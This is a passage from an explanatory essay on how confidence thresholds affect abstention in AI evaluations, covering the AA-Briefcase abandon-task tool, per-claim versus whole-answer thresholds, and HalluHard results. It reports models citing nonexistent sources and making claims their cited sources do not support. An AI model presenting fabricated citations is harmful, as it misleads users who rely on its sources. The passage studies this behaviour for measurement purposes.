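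In some agent tests, low confidence is not a valid reason to abstain. In AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, Artificial Analysis gives agents a tool for abandoning a task. The instructions restrict it to tasks the agent has concluded are impossible, such as when a necessary file is missing, and forbid using it "to escape difficulty". An agent with a 20% chance of success should therefore still submit its work. An agent's use of the tool would show how well it recognizes impossible tasks, but not how it responds to a confidence threshold.

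### Answers with many claims

A long answer contains many claims, each with its own chance of being right. Suppose a user asks about a scientist, and the model's confidence is 0.95 for her field, 0.8 for the year she won an award, and 0.6 for her birthplace. If the threshold applies to each claim separately, the expected gains from including them are as follows.

| Claim | Confidence | Gain at t = 0.7 | Decision | Gain at t = 0.9 | Decision |
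|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 0.95 | +0.83 | Include | +0.5 | Include |
| Award year | 0.8 | +0.33 | Include | −1.0 | Omit |
| Birthplace | 0.6 | −0.33 | Omit | −3.0 | Omit |

If an answer should contain two claims at a confidence threshold of 0.7 but only one at 0.9, a model can follow the threshold perfectly by dropping a claim, without ever saying "I don't know". Counting only refusals would then give an abstention rate of zero at both thresholds.

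Applying the threshold to the whole answer gives a different result. If the three claims are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. A model that must give all three or none should refuse at both thresholds, even though it is 95% sure of the scientist's field. If the claims aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 35% to 60%, which is still too low. An instruction to "answer only if you are at least 70% sure" doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to each claim or to the whole answer.

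Models can also make a claim less precise instead of omitting it. "She won the award around 2010" is more likely to be right than "she won it in 2010". A higher threshold might therefore produce vaguer answers with the same number of claims.

Longer answers have more chances to be wrong. An answer with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims, which created more chances for error.

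A single sentence with a citation can combine claims of very different reliability. On HalluHard's research questions, web search reduced the rate at which Claude cited nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases its claims still weren't supported by the cited source. A model that applied a 90% confidence threshold to each part might keep the reference and omit the details it attributes to the source.

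A threshold sweep for long answers would need a fixed list of claims for each question. Researchers could ask the model for a full answer with no threshold, split that answer into claims, and measure the model's confidence in each. They could then ask for the answer again at several thresholds and record which claims the model keeps, omits or makes vaguer. A claim that is missing at 70% and returns at 90% would be a reversal, but the model might have omitted it at 70% for reasons of style or space. Repeating the request at a single threshold would show how often claims appear or disappear by chance.
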